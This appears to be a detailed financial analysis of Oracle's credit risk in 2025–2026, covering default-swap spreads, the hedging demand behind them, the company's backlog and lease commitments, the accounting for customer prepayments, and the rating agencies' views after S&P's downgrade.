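yearly default rate = spread / (1 − recovery rate) = 0.0198 / (1 − 0.4) = 3.3%

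At that rate, Oracle has a 96.7 percent chance of avoiding default each year. Its chance of avoiding default for all five years is 0.967 to the fifth power, or about 85 percent, which leaves about a 15 percent chance of default. A spread of 125 basis points implies a default chance of 2.1 percent a year and about 10 percent over five years.

Spinel Capital's *What the Bond Market Knows* (2026) used the same recovery rate and put the probability of default implied by March's prices in the "low-to-mid teens". The broker Pepperstone's *Oracle Earnings Miss* (2025) read a spread of 112 basis points as a 10 percent chance of default, slightly more than the 9 percent the formula gives.

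The implied chance of default depends on the recovery rate, which nobody knows in advance. At 198 basis points, a recovery rate of 20 percent implies a 12 percent chance of default over five years, while a rate of 60 percent implies 22 percent. When bondholders recover more, the seller of the insurance loses less in each default, so the same premium implies more frequent defaults.

The larger problem is that sellers charge more than they need to cover their average losses, and the formula counts the extra as additional risk of default. Suppose everyone agreed that Oracle had a 1 percent chance of defaulting each year. A seller insuring $10 million of Oracle's debt would lose an average of $60,000 a year, but few people would accept $60,000 a year to risk losing $6 million. Sellers also charge extra because Oracle would be most likely to default in a general collapse of AI investment, when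 their other investments would probably be losing money too.

If half of the 198 basis points was this extra charge, the chance of default over five years was about 8 percent, not 15. Nobody can observe the split directly. Historically, far fewer than 15 percent of companies with credit ratings like Oracle's have defaulted within five years, which suggests that the extra charge is often large. However, few of those companies were borrowing on this scale to serve one unprofitable customer. The 15 percent is best read as an upper estimate under the usual recovery assumption, and changes in it are more informative than its level.

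### From 36 to 198

Oracle's spread was under 50 basis points before news of the OpenAI contract, according to Particle.news' *Oracle Selloff Deepens as OpenAI Exposure Fuels Credit Concerns*. Most of the later figures come from ICE Data Services, which collects prices for bonds and swaps:

| Date | Spread in basis points | Yearly cost of insuring $10 million | Implied chance of default over five years |
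|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | 36 | $36,000 | 3% |
| 19 November 2025, highest during the day | 111 | $111,000 | 9% |
| Late November 2025 | 125 | $125,000 | 10% |
| 2 December 2025, close | 128 | $128,000 | 10% |
| 11 December 2025, highest during the day | 141 | $141,000 | 11% |
| 27 March 2026, close | 198 | $198,000 | 15% |

The June and 2 December figures appear in *Oracle’s bond-market stress climbs to a 16-year high*, a news story reposted by MEXC, and the 19 November figure appears in Treasury & Risk (2025).

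Figures from different providers are hard to compare. On 17 November, Axios' *Investors sour on Big Tech debt amid AI arms race* (2025) reported a Bank of America figure of 80 basis points. Two days later, ICE recorded 111. Some of that gap may be a real rise, but the bank was probably using older prices or a different source.

In late November, Morgan Stanley's credit analysts Lindsay Tyler and David Hamburger warned that the spread could soon pass 150 and might approach 200 if Oracle continued to say little about how it would pay for its data centers (Jacobs, *Oracle's credit risk is spiking*). Oracle explained its funding plan in February, and its swaps fell 17 percent the next day (Fortune, 2026). But less than two months later the spread was at 198, so a lack of information can't have been the whole problem. Spinel Capital blames Oracle's continued dependence on OpenAI.

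March was also a bad month for credit in general. The war in Iran had raised fears of a global recession, and investors worried that AI would damage other companies' businesses. An index of swaps on highly rated North American companies moved by an average of 2.2 basis points a day, about three times the average in the months before the war. Trading in the main swap indexes in the United States and Europe reached almost $4.5 trillion in the first quarter, a record. But Treasury & Risk (2026) found that market-wide protection cost much less than in 2022, and less than during the tariff scare of April 2025. Oracle's spread was well above its level in either period, so the war explains only part of the rise.

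### Whether March set a record

The price of credit default swaps on Oracle's debt narrowly exceeded its 2008 peak in March 2026. In the Chinese financial news report *AI风向标！甲骨文债券CDS升至历史新高*, which is based on ICE data, 赵 gave the close on 27 March as 198.18 basis points and called it the peak until July. Kass (2026), in *Oracle Is a Canary in the Coal Mine*, relayed a 2008 peak of about 197.8, which other reports round to 198. The difference is about 0.4 basis points, or roughly $400 a year on $10 million of debt. Dealers' buying and selling prices for a single company's swaps usually differ by more than that.

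ICE's figures for Oracle begin only in late 2008, according to 凤凰网's *AI信贷市场已现“恐慌迹象”？* (2026), and GMT8 Press (2026) dates the earlier peak to December of that year. The investment bank Lehman Brothers had failed in September, so Oracle's swaps could have been more expensive for a few weeks that autumn without appearing in the series. The evidence therefore supports calling the record close the highest since ICE's data began, but not the highest ever.

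Several other figures for March are in circulation:

- **120 to 150.** Particle.news, which summarizes other outlets' stories, gives this range without a date or a data provider. It can't describe the end of the month. ICE's price rose 7.9 basis points on 27 March to reach 198.58 during the day, so it had closed at about 191 the day before. The range may fit early March, or it may simply be out of date.
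- **198 on 31 March.** The spread may well have closed near 198 again that day, but it did not set a new high, because the 27 March close was still the record in July. Spinel Capital's dating of the record to April seems to be a mistake for the same reason.
- **203.** This was the highest price during the day on 20 July, after a close of 198.23 on 17 July had beaten March's record by a twentieth of a basis point. Oracle's swaps have since become far more expensive, reaching 384.87 on 4 December 2026, according to BriefTea's *Oracle debt insurance hits record high as shares slide*.

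Comparisons with 2008 are more misleading than the dispute over decimal places. In December 2008, with the banking system in crisis, insurance against default was expensive for almost every company. In March 2026, the price was about the same for Oracle but not for most of its peers. Particle.news puts Alphabet's spread at roughly 45 basis points. Investors in 2008 feared for the whole financial system, while those in 2026 were worried about Oracle in particular, or about something they thought Oracle represented.

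### Who bought the insurance

DTCC, a company that processes financial trades, keeps records of about 98 percent of the world's credit default swaps. Its *CDS Top 15 Report Quarterly Apr 2026* (2026) lists Oracle as the company with the most insured debt on 27 March, at $6.0 billion, ahead of Bank of America. This is the net amount, after each firm's purchases and sales of Oracle protection cancel out. The gross amount was $23.0 billion. If Oracle defaulted and bondholders recovered 40 percent, the sellers as a group would owe about $3.6 billion.

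The net figure had grown by 466 percent in a year, so it must have been about $1.1 billion in March 2025. The same arithmetic gives $2.7 billion for September 2025, around the time of the OpenAI contract. It reached $4.9 billion by late December, according to DTCC's *CDS Top 15 Report Quarterly Dec2025* (2025). Trading grew even faster. Jigar Patel, a credit strategist at Barclays, counted $9.2 billion of trades in the ten weeks to 5 December, up from $410 million in the same period of 2024.

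Banks that had been unable to sell construction loans, such as the $38 billion for Vantage's campuses, were an important source of this demand. Tyler and Hamburger thought these loans were a major reason for the hedging, more so than Oracle's own bonds. They said some of the demand might disappear once the banks sold the loans, but the new owners might then want protection too.

A swap on Oracle is an imperfect hedge for such a loan, because it would pay nothing if Vantage failed to repay the bank while Oracle kept paying its own bondholders. It is also expensive. A bank that insured its Vantage loan in full at 125 basis points would keep half of its 2.5-point margin over the benchmark rate, or $12.5 million a year on a $1 billion loan. At 198 basis points it would keep only $5.2 million. Oracle doesn't pay for the swaps, but their price can still hurt it by making banks less willing to lend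 to the developers who build its data centers.

Oracle's bondholders bought protection as well. GMT8 Press reports that about $120 billion of Oracle's bonds were in Bloomberg's index of investment-grade US corporate bonds, more than for any other company outside banking. A fund manager whose performance is measured against that index takes a risk by selling all of the fund's Oracle bonds. Selling could also bring a heavy loss, since one of Oracle's 30-year bonds was trading at 65 cents on the dollar in November. Buying a swap lets the manager keep the bonds and limit losses.

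Other buyers, including hedge funds, held no Oracle debt but wanted something that would rise in value if the AI boom ended. Oracle's swaps were a convenient choice because the company had lower credit ratings than Microsoft or Alphabet and was closely tied to OpenAI, whose shares didn't trade on any exchange. The swaps were also becoming easy to buy and sell, which attracted more traders. Lisa Shalett, the chief investment officer of Morgan Stanley Wealth Management, told Fortune in October 2025 that she checked their price every morning, Lichtenberg and Roytburg reported. She expected it to give an early sign that people were getting nervous.

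These buyers can profit even if Oracle makes every payment on time. Someone who bought protection on $10 million of debt at 111 basis points in November could have sold the same protection at 198 in late March. They would then collect $198,000 a year and pay $111,000, gaining $87,000 a year for about four and a half more years. Traders would value that stream at roughly $340,000 in March, allowing for interest and the chance that a default would end it early. The buyer would have paid about $40,000 in premiums by then, leaving a profit of around $300,000.

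### Does hedging inflate the price?

If many of the buyers were betting on AI or protecting loans to someone else, the price may be a poorer guide to Oracle's condition than it seems. The net amount insured rose almost sixfold in a year, and all those buyers had to find sellers. The $6 billion insured was large for this market, but it equaled only about 4 percent of Oracle's own debt and less than a sixth of the Vantage loans alone. In a market that small, a few nervous banks can push up the price for everyone. John Lloyd, who runs global credit at an investment firm, thought the rising spread reflected how much borrowing AI would require, not a negative view of Oracle's business.

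A rush of buyers specifically for Oracle helps explain the climb to 141 in December, but it is a weaker explanation for the move to 198 in March. According to DTCC, the net amount insured on Oracle grew by 83 percent in the last quarter of 2025, while it shrank for most of the other companies in its top fifteen. In the first quarter of 2026 the amount for Oracle grew by another 22 percent, but it also grew for all the others, and faster for Bank of America, Barclays and Citigroup.

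Oracle's bonds lost value too, which is the best reply to the argument that the swap trading is a bet on AI in general. The 30-year bond that fell to 65 cents had dropped about 8 percent since October. On 11 December, when the swap price jumped by as much as 17 basis points, the extra yield on Oracle's bonds due in 2055 rose by 20 basis points, according to Treasury & Risk. That autumn, Oracle's bonds also did worse than Bloomberg's index of high-grade corporate bonds. People selling the bonds are getting rid of Oracle's debt itself, so their selling is harder to dismiss as a bet on AI.

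Oracle's bonds and credit default swaps moved together less closely in the spring. On the day the swap spread passed 198 basis points, BondbloX described Oracle's dollar bonds as stable. Those due in 2045 yielded 7.2 percent, which is high for an investment-grade company.

A more systematic test compares the price of a swap with the extra yield on a bond of similar length. Both compensate investors for the risk that Oracle defaults, so they should be close. If hedging had pushed swap prices up sharply, they would be well above the bonds' extra yield. S&P Global's *Not All Investment‑Grade Tech Credit Trades the Same* (2026) found that Oracle's swaps ranged from 18 basis points above its bonds to 50 below, and that the gap repeatedly closed. Meta's swaps ranged from zero to 37 basis points below its bonds, and the gap varied about half as much.

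These figures limit how much hedging could have distorted the price. If Oracle's swap spread would normally be 18 basis points below its bond spread, in the middle of Meta's range, and was 18 above it on 27 March, the largest gap S&P Global found, then hedging would account for about 36 of the 198 basis points. Without hedging, the implied chance of default over five years would be 13 percent instead of 15, and the swap spread would still be more than four times its June 2025 level.

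The bond market isn't a fully independent check, though. When swaps cost less than a bond's extra yield, an investor can buy both and keep the difference with little exposure to a default. When swaps cost more, a trader can sell swaps and short the bonds. Either trade narrows the gap between the swaps' cost and the extra yield, so heavy buying of swaps can also push bond yields up. In 2025 Morgan Stanley advised clients to buy Oracle's bonds and swaps together, expecting the swaps to gain more than the bonds lost, but by late November it was recommending the swaps alone.

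Hedging probably made Oracle's credit default swaps more volatile and somewhat more expensive. But it can't explain most of the price increase unless it also distorted the much larger market for Oracle's bonds by about as much.

### Why shares rose while credit stayed wary

Oracle's shares jumped after the results on 10 March. Swap prices may have eased for a few days, but they were at about 191 basis points by 26 March. Shareholders and lenders could both have read the results correctly, because a plan can make a company more valuable while making its debt less safe.

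Imagine a company that owes $100 billion. In five years it will be worth either $300 billion or $150 billion, with equal odds. It then starts a bigger project with the same debt, after which it will be worth either $500 billion or $50 billion:

| Billions of dollars | Good outcome | Bad outcome | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenders, before the project | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Shareholders, before the project | 200 | 50 | 125 |
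| Lenders, with the project | 100 | 50 | 75 |
| Shareholders, with the project | 400 | 0 | 200 |

The project raises the company's average value from $225 billion to $275 billion. On average, shareholders gain $75 billion and lenders lose $25 billion, because only shareholders benefit from the good outcome.

Oracle's higher revenue forecast raised the potential upside, but the company would have to spend more to meet the forecast and would not yet say how much. Customer-funded capacity reassured lenders somewhat, but it covered only a small part of the backlog.

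Spinel Capital attributes the disagreement to the backlog, which shareholders treat as revenue that hasn't arrived yet and lenders treat as a large unsecured claim on OpenAI, a customer that has never made a profit. In its view, only the lenders allow for "the difference between a contract and a collection". That is a little unfair to the shareholders. Even after the jump on 10 March, Oracle's shares were at only about half their September peak, so shareholders had also lowered their estimate of the chance that OpenAI would pay.

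## June to September 2026: what Oracle's accounts say it owes and is owed

In June 2026 Oracle published detailed figures for its backlog, which shareholders were using to value the company, and for its payment commitments, which worried lenders. It reported its fiscal 2026 results on 10 June and filed its annual report later that month. It reported results for the quarter to August on 10 September.

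| Billions of dollars | Fiscal 2025 | Fiscal 2026 | June to August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 57.4 | 67.4 | 19.3 |
| Cash from operations | 20.8 | 32.0 | 23.1 |
| Capital expenditure | 21.2 | 55.7 | 28.5 |
| Free cash flow | −0.4 | −23.7 | −5.4 |
| Backlog at the end of the period | 138 | 638 | 664 |
| Bonds and other borrowings at the end of the period | 92.6 | 129.5 | 125.3 |

Oracle spent more than ever in the summer quarter, yet its cash rose by almost $8 billion, its debt fell, and its free cash flow was much less negative than in the winter. Customers had paid it $11.4 billion in advance, and investors had bought $20 billion of new shares. Without those two sums, the same spending would have reduced Oracle's cash by about $24 billion.

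Oracle's margins on added infrastructure revenue appear to have improved. A rough test, which attributes all the added cost of cloud services and software to infrastructure, puts them at 15 percent for the quarter to February, 33 percent for the quarter to May and 31 percent for the quarter to August. The last two are close to the 32 percent that Magouyrk had claimed. Job cuts may have raised the later figures by lowering other costs in the same line of the accounts, but the improvement is large enough that they probably don't explain all of it.

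Much of Oracle's spending has not yet reduced its profits, though. Oracle doesn't start depreciating an asset until it is ready for use, and at the end of May, $40 billion of its property and equipment was not yet in service, up from $16.5 billion a year earlier. Depreciation was $3.2 billion in the summer quarter, or $12.6 billion a year at that rate, compared with $7.6 billion in all of fiscal 2026.

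### The plan to raise $40 billion

In June, Oracle said it expected to raise about $40 billion in fiscal 2027 by issuing debt and shares. Half would come from the at-the-market program it had announced in February. It also repeated that it did not expect to issue more debt in calendar 2026.

Maxson, the new finance chief, told analysts that Oracle's "net cash outlay" for capital expenditure would be about $70 billion in fiscal 2027 (SiliconANGLE, 2026). This measure excludes equipment that customers pay for in advance, which she put at $20 to $25 billion, and adjusts for short-term financing from Oracle's manufacturers. Total capital expenditure would therefore be roughly $90 to $95 billion, compared with $55.7 billion the year before.

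The plan covers what Oracle needs, but with little to spare. Besides the $70 billion, Oracle had $7 billion of debt to repay during the year and was paying dividends at a rate of about $6 billion a year, so it needed about $83 billion. Its operations brought in $31 billion in the twelve months to August, not counting prepayments, and the $40 billion of new money brings the total to $71 billion. Oracle could take the remaining $12 billion from the $31 billion of cash it held in May, leaving about $19 billion.

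By the end of August, Oracle had sold all $20 billion of the shares, the half of the plan that lenders like best, which left about $20 billion to borrow. At its investor day in October, Oracle capped new borrowing at $20 billion and promised that free cash flow would reach $30 billion, according to *Oracle Just Promised $30 Billion in Free Cash Flow* (Ehsan, 2026). If the cap covers fiscal 2027, it confirms the June plan without reducing the planned borrowing.

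Oracle was preparing to borrow again less than five months after it had said it didn't expect to do so in calendar 2026. On 2 November, the rating agency Fitch gave a BBB rating to bonds that Oracle was proposing to sell, according to 东方财富网's *惠誉确认甲骨文“BBB”发行人评级* (2026), a Chinese financial news report.

### Promises in both directions

Oracle owed $130.1 billion of principal on 31 May 2026, according to the notes to its annual report, and more than two-thirds of that is due after fiscal 2031. This is a strength, because Oracle would have to refinance only a small part of its debt in a bad year for the bond market. Its main bank credit line requires its earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortization to be at least three times its net interest expense. A simple version of that ratio was nearly eight for fiscal 2026.

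Oracle also had $13.3 billion of binding purchase commitments, mainly for data center power. After the year ended, it signed commitments for another $19 billion of cloud equipment over five years. The largest item is the $260 billion of leases that had not begun. Oracle expects most of them to start by fiscal 2029 but doesn't publish a yearly schedule of the rent. The table assumes that the leases start evenly over three years and run for 17 years each, the middle of Oracle's range, and that the $19 billion is spent evenly over its term.

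| Billions of dollars, 31 May 2026 | Fiscal 2027 | Fiscal 2028–29 | Fiscal 2030–31 | Later | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debt principal | 7 | 16 | 17 | 90 | 130 |
| Rent on leases already begun | 4 | 9 | 9 | 32 | 53 |
| Rent on leases not yet begun (timing estimated) | 3 | 20 | 31 | 206 | 260 |
| Purchase commitments, including the $19 billion | 6 | 10 | 9 | 8 | 32 |
| **Oracle owes** | **20** | **54** | **66** | **336** | **476** |
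| **Customers owe Oracle (backlog)** | **77** | **217** | **217** | **128** | **638** |

Some rows and columns don't add up exactly because of rounding. The last row comes from Oracle's forecast that 12 percent of the backlog will become revenue within a year, 34 percent in the next two years, 34 percent in the two years after that, and the rest later.

Over the five years to the end of May 2031, customers have promised to pay Oracle about $510 billion, and Oracle has promised to pay others about $140 billion. By then, if everything goes to plan, Oracle will have earned 80 percent of its backlog but paid only about a fifth of the rent on the leases that had not yet begun. After that, it owes far more than its present customers have promised. It will presumably sign new customers in the meantime, and its lenders are relying on that.

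The early years are also less comfortable than the table suggests, because it leaves out staff, much of the power, and interest of about $5.7 billion a year. Above all, it leaves out most of the equipment needed to earn the backlog, which Oracle has not yet committed to buying. Magouyrk's example contract needed about $25 billion of equipment for $60 billion of revenue. At that ratio, the $500 billion that Oracle added to its backlog in fiscal 2026 would require about $210 billion of equipment, some of which Oracle already has.

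A large part of what Oracle is owed depends on one company, OpenAI, while Oracle owes its own debts to many lenders and landlords. No customer accounted for 10 percent of Oracle's revenue in fiscal 2026, so OpenAI must have paid it less than $6.7 billion. Yet OpenAI's $300 billion contract equaled 47 percent of the backlog in May. Companies have to disclose when one customer provides 10 percent of their revenue, but not when one provides half of their backlog, as the analyst Rod Dubitsky pointed out in November (Dubitsky, 2026, *AI Patient Zero*).

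Dubitsky calculates that the AI build-out would fall about $172 billion short if customers paid 75 percent of what they promised, and $514 billion short if they paid 25 percent. If the shortfall changes at a constant rate, it disappears almost exactly when customers pay in full, which means he counts costs about as large as the whole backlog and leaves no room for profit. This is much harsher than Oracle's claimed gross margin of 30 to 40 percent, which the last two quarters support. His figures are still a fair warning that Oracle's costs would not shrink along with its customers' payments.

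Oracle's commitments for leases not yet begun had reached $288 billion by 31 August, according to EconoTimes' *Oracle Reports $288 Billion in Future Lease Commitments Amid Cash Flow Gap* (2026). They had grown by $28 billion in three months, slightly more than the backlog had. Oracle expected 13 percent of the backlog, or about $86 billion, to become revenue within the next year.

### A fifteen-year lease behind a five-year contract

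Oracle warns in its annual report that the terms of its leases "typically do not align with the duration and pricing of customer contracts". When a lease outlasts a customer's contract, Oracle may have to pay a higher rent in later years while new customers pay less for the same space. It faces a similar problem with electricity, because its power contracts may also outlast its customers' contracts and power can become more expensive after Oracle has fixed a customer's price.

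In the earlier example, Oracle rents out $10 billion of chips for $4 billion a year for five years. Its running costs of $0.72 billion a year include $0.5 billion of rent on a fifteen-year lease. After paying for the chips and running costs, Oracle has $6.4 billion left at the end of the contract, but it still owes ten more years of rent.

If the chips are then worn out and later customers bring their own, those customers pay Oracle $1.06 billion a year to house and run them. That covers the $0.72 billion of costs and leaves a small profit. If the building is empty, Oracle saves on power and staff but still pays the rent.

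| What happens | Years 1–5 | Years 6–15 | Whole lease |
|---|---|---|---|
| New customers take over at once and pay $1.06 billion a year | 6.4 | 3.4 | 9.8 |
| The building is empty for a year first | 6.4 | 2.6 | 9.0 |
| New customers pay 30 percent less | 6.4 | 0.2 | 6.6 |
| New customers pay half as much | 6.4 | −1.9 | 4.5 |
| Nobody rents the building again | 6.4 | −5.0 | 1.4 |
| Nobody rents it again, and the rent rises 3 percent a year | 6.2 | −6.6 | −0.4 |
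| The first customer leaves after three years, and nobody rents it again | −1.2 | −5.0 | −6.2 |

The amounts are in billions of dollars, before interest, overheads and tax. The last row assumes the chips are worthless once the customer leaves, which is probably too pessimistic.

The mismatch is less damaging here than it may seem if the first customer pays for all five years, because Oracle then earns enough to cover ten years of rent on an empty building, as long as the rent doesn't rise. Oracle would also lose less by charging new customers half the normal price than by leaving the building empty. It takes a large loss if the first customer leaves early, because it then has neither the profit from the contract nor a customer to help cover the rent.

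This depends on Oracle keeping the $6.4 billion. Oracle is expanding so fast that it will probably have spent the money on the next data center long before the lease ends. The example also covers only one building, while OpenAI's contract covers several campuses.

### The $75 billion of hardware

In June, Oracle put "the prepaid and customer supplied hardware portions" of its large AI contracts at $75 billion. The $29 billion it reported in March was the value of whole contracts, so comparing the two figures doesn't show how fast these arrangements have grown.

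Oracle didn't say how much of the $75 billion would be prepayments and how much would be hardware that customers supply. By the end of August it had received $16 billion of prepayments, including $4.6 billion before June. If Maxson's forecast for the fiscal year is right, total prepayments will reach $25 to $30 billion by May 2027. The other $45 to $50 billion would be later prepayments or customer-supplied hardware.

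For Oracle's lenders, $75 billion is a large sum that someone other than Oracle has to provide. It is a little over a third of the estimated $210 billion of equipment needed to meet the growth in the backlog, and Oracle would still have to pay for most of the rest.

In September, Oracle said it had signed more than $30 billion of new AI contracts with "no incremental impact on its plans to raise capital". Oracle can sign a lease without raising money, so this statement can be true without covering Oracle's lease commitments, which grew by $28 billion in the same quarter.

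### Are prepayments loans?

In September Oracle announced record operating cash flow for a first quarter, up 184 percent to $23 billion, and credited its "strong operating income". Almost half of that cash was customers' prepayments. Dubitsky calls this a "dodgy cash flow trick" and argues that prepayments shouldn't count as operating cash flow, because Oracle itself accounts for them as loans.

He is partly right about the accounting. Under US rules, when a customer pays well before it receives a service, the seller has to consider whether the customer is in effect lending it money. If the gap is longer than a year and the effect is significant, the seller records interest on the payment. Oracle records this interest at roughly the rate it would pay to borrow.

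Suppose a customer pays $10 billion today for computing that Oracle will deliver evenly over five years, and Oracle's borrowing rate is 5.7 percent. Oracle records about $2.35 billion of revenue a year, or $11.8 billion in total. It also records the $1.8 billion difference between that revenue and the payment as interest expense, so its profit before tax over the five years is the same as if it had recorded $10 billion of revenue and no interest.

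The interest on customer prepayments doesn't count against Oracle's gross margin. If Oracle gives a customer a discount for paying early, much of the discount can appear in its accounts as interest instead of lower revenue. That weakens Oracle's statement that customer-funded contracts had "no degradation in margin", since the margin might look the same even if Oracle had given a discount to get the money. The interest was too small to matter in fiscal 2026, but it will grow along with the prepayments.

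The cash flow statement instead sorts cash by its source, so money that customers pay for a service is operating cash, while money from lenders is financing. Oracle includes the prepayments in operating cash flow, on a separate line, and records what it owes the customer as deferred revenue instead of borrowing. This is the normal treatment, and the full statement shows the amount. Oracle's announcement was misleading mainly because its text credited operating income and didn't mention the prepayments.

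Removing them has a large effect:

| Billions of dollars | Fiscal 2026 | June to August 2026 | Twelve months to August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating cash flow as reported | 32.0 | 23.1 | 46.9 |
| Prepayments | 4.6 | 11.4 | 16.0 |
| Operating cash flow without them | 27.4 | 11.7 | 31.0 |
| Free cash flow as reported | −23.7 | −5.4 | −28.7 |
| Free cash flow without them | −28.3 | −16.8 | −44.7 |

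Operating cash flow in the summer quarter rose 184 percent from a year earlier, or 44 percent without the prepayments.

Neither treatment changes the total cash a contract produces. Suppose the customer in the $10 billion example pays for the chips in advance and Oracle credits the payment against the customer's bills over five years. As Oracle reports it, free cash flow is zero when it buys the chips and $1.28 billion a year afterwards. If the prepayment counts as a loan, free cash flow is minus $10 billion at first and $3.28 billion a year afterwards, and Oracle uses $2 billion of that each year to repay the customer. Free cash flow adds up to $6.4 billion either way. Oracle's method raises reported cash flow early on and lowers it later, so the reported figure will fall if new prepayments stop while Oracle is still crediting old ones against customers' bills.

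A prepayment differs from a bond because Oracle repays it with computing instead of cash, as long as it delivers on time, and doesn't have to find new lenders on a fixed date. Software customers have long paid Oracle for a year's support in advance, and few people call that borrowing. But Oracle can use that money as it likes, while it needs the AI prepayments to buy chips.

Oracle's reported free cash flow of minus $5.4 billion is the right figure for judging how much it has to raise from investors, because its customers did provide the money. But a customer's payment for chips that Oracle has yet to install is weak evidence that its business generates enough cash to pay for the data centers, so Dubitsky's approach is better for judging that.

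Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Oracle, Capital Expenditure by Another Name*, pointed out that Oracle had reported the quarter's capital expenditure both as $28.5 billion and as a "net cash outlay" of $18 billion, and attributed the gap to customer prepayments and supplier finance. Prepayments exceeded the gap, because Oracle's repayment of $0.8 billion of supplier finance that quarter offset part of them. Subtracting the $18 billion from operating cash flow of $23.1 billion counts the prepayments twice, since they also raised operating cash flow, and wrongly suggests that Oracle had $5.1 billion to spare.

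The choice also affects whether Oracle seems to be reducing its debt. Its bonds and other borrowings fell by $4.2 billion over the summer, but if the prepayments count as borrowing too, its debt rose by about $7 billion, to $141 billion.

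## July to November 2026: the downgrade and the dispute over Oracle's rating

On 9 July 2026, a month after Oracle reported its results for fiscal 2026, Standard and Poor's (S&P) cut the company's credit rating from BBB to BBB-, one step above junk. It had given the rating a negative outlook a year earlier. According to PPC Land, a marketing news site, S&P admitted in its report that it had "underestimated the scale of the investments required to expand the AI business".

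S&P had forecast capital expenditure of $60 billion for fiscal 2027, but Oracle later forecast $90 to $95 billion. S&P attributed most of the increase to higher component prices and new contracts. It raised its forecast of Oracle's cash deficit for the year from $24 billion to nearly $42 billion, even after counting customers' prepayments. It also thought Oracle was becoming riskier as it relied less on steady software income. Rented infrastructure brought in 27 percent of revenue in fiscal 2026, and S&P expected that share to reach almost 60 percent by fiscal 2028.

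About half of the backlog came from OpenAI, which S&P called a "key credit risk" (The Decoder, *S&P Global sees OpenAI as a "key credit risk" for Oracle*). If OpenAI couldn't pay, Oracle would be left with the leases, while larger cloud companies could use spare capacity for their own work. S&P also saw new competition from SpaceX, which had begun leasing computing capacity to Anthropic and Alphabet.

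Lenders had anticipated much of this. The price of insuring Oracle's debt reached 203 basis points on 20 July, only slightly above its peak in March, when all three big rating agencies still rated Oracle two steps above junk. Ranganathan's *Oracle Corp goes for high-stakes ratings gamble in AI strategy*, a Reuters analysis from 4 August, reported that it then rose to 215, an 18-year high. By the usual formula, 215 basis points implies a 17 percent chance of default over five years. Oracle's shares had halved since June, to $129.

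### Where Moody's and Fitch stand

| Agency | Rating | Steps above junk | Outlook | Latest decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S&P | BBB- | One | Stable | Cut from BBB on 9 July 2026 |
| Moody's | Baa2 | Two | Negative | Left unchanged on 2 November 2026 |
| Fitch | BBB | Two | Stable | Left unchanged on 2 November 2026 |

Moody's has had a negative outlook on Oracle since 28 July 2025 (*Moody’s revises Oracle’s outlook to negative amid AI expansion*, 2025). In February 2026 it wrote that leverage, the ratio of debt to yearly earnings, "could approach 5x temporarily". In November it put the ratio above 4 and estimated that Oracle's AI infrastructure projects, including chips and leased buildings, could cost a total of more than $500 billion. It attributed the negative outlook to the size of the spending, uncertainty about the financing and Oracle's dependence on OpenAI, according to 东方财富网's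 *穆迪确认甲骨文“Baa2”高级无担保债务评级 维持负面展望* (2026). Moody's also subtracts dividends when it calculates free cash flow, so its figure for the twelve months to August was minus $35 billion, compared with minus $28.7 billion in Oracle's accounts.

Fitch is the most optimistic. It expects revenue to pass $180 billion in 2029, capital expenditure to fall sharply in fiscal 2029 and 2030, and free cash flow to turn clearly positive in fiscal 2029, 东方财富网 reported. In October 2025 it had forecast that leverage would approach 3.5 in fiscal 2026 and then fall (*Fitch affirms Oracle’s BBB rating amid AI infrastructure investments* (2025)). In February it said it would act if leverage stayed above 3.5, or above 4 with rents included. A rough calculation from Oracle's accounts puts leverage without rents at about 3.8 in May, so Fitch's stable outlook depends on leverage not staying that high.

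### How an agency calculates leverage

To measure leverage, all three agencies divide a company's debt by its earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortization (EBITDA), which is roughly what the business earns in a year before it pays lenders, tax authorities and equipment suppliers. Leverage of 4 means the debt equals four years of EBITDA. Each agency compares its forecast of leverage with the threshold it has set for the rating, but it also judges the quality of the business.

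Ranganathan divided Oracle's reported debt by its fiscal 2026 EBITDA and got 4.3, which implies EBITDA of about $30 billion. In May, Andrew Chang, S&P's analyst for Oracle, put leverage at 3.6, even though S&P counts leases as debt. S&P's figure can be lower because the agency adjusts both debt and earnings. It usually adds lease liabilities to debt and subtracts cash. It then adds rent back to earnings, since it has already treated the lease as a loan, and also adds back employees' pay in shares, which uses no cash.

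| Billions of dollars, fiscal 2026 | Unadjusted | Adjusted |
|---|---|---|
| Bonds and other borrowings | 129.5 | 129.5 |
| Lease liabilities on the balance sheet | – | 38.0 |
| Cash | – | −31.3 |
| **Debt** | **129.5** | **136.2** |
| EBITDA | 30.1 | 30.1 |
| Rent (approximate) | – | 4.0 |
| Pay in shares | – | 4.2 |
| **Yearly earnings** | **30.1** | **38.3** |
| **Leverage** | **4.3** | **3.6** |

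The adjusted column is reconstructed from Oracle's accounts, and its exact match with Chang's figure is partly luck. S&P would probably make other, smaller adjustments.

S&P's leverage limit for a BBB rating was 4. S&P forecast leverage in the mid-4s for fiscal 2027, and Chang expected a peak of 4.4 over the two fiscal years after May. The limit for BBB- is 4.5, so at 4.4, earnings about 2 percent below forecast would take Oracle past it. A brief breach would not meet S&P's condition for a downgrade, which is that Oracle "sustains" leverage above 4.5.

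S&P's forecast of Oracle's leverage ratio had improved before the downgrade. S&P had earlier expected a ratio of 4.8 for fiscal 2027, and Oracle's sales of preferred stock and ordinary shares helped lower that forecast. Leverage alone therefore can't explain why the downgrade came in July. The larger cash deficit and the shift toward AI infrastructure had changed S&P's view of the business.

Dubitsky made a different complaint about the threshold in December 2025, when he criticized S&P for loosening its downgrade trigger, a change the agency had acknowledged. The looser trigger let Oracle's leverage rise further before a cut. The 4.5 limit set in July applies to a lower rating, so it is not a second loosening. The earlier change is harder to defend. An agency can reasonably tolerate more debt if it expects the debt to be temporary, but raising the limit as the borrower approaches it gives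 lenders less warning. S&P eventually cut the rating, with its leverage forecast still above the looser limit.

### Counting leases that haven't begun

At the end of May, Oracle had committed to pay $260 billion in rent on leases that had not yet begun, almost twice the adjusted debt in the table. Whether Oracle looks investment-grade depends largely on how an analyst treats that sum.

PPC Land reports that S&P added the $260 billion to Oracle's debt, but S&P can't have added all of it at once. With the full amount, debt would be $396 billion, and Oracle would need EBITDA of $90 billion, equal to its entire revenue forecast for fiscal 2027, to bring leverage down to 4.4 times EBITDA.

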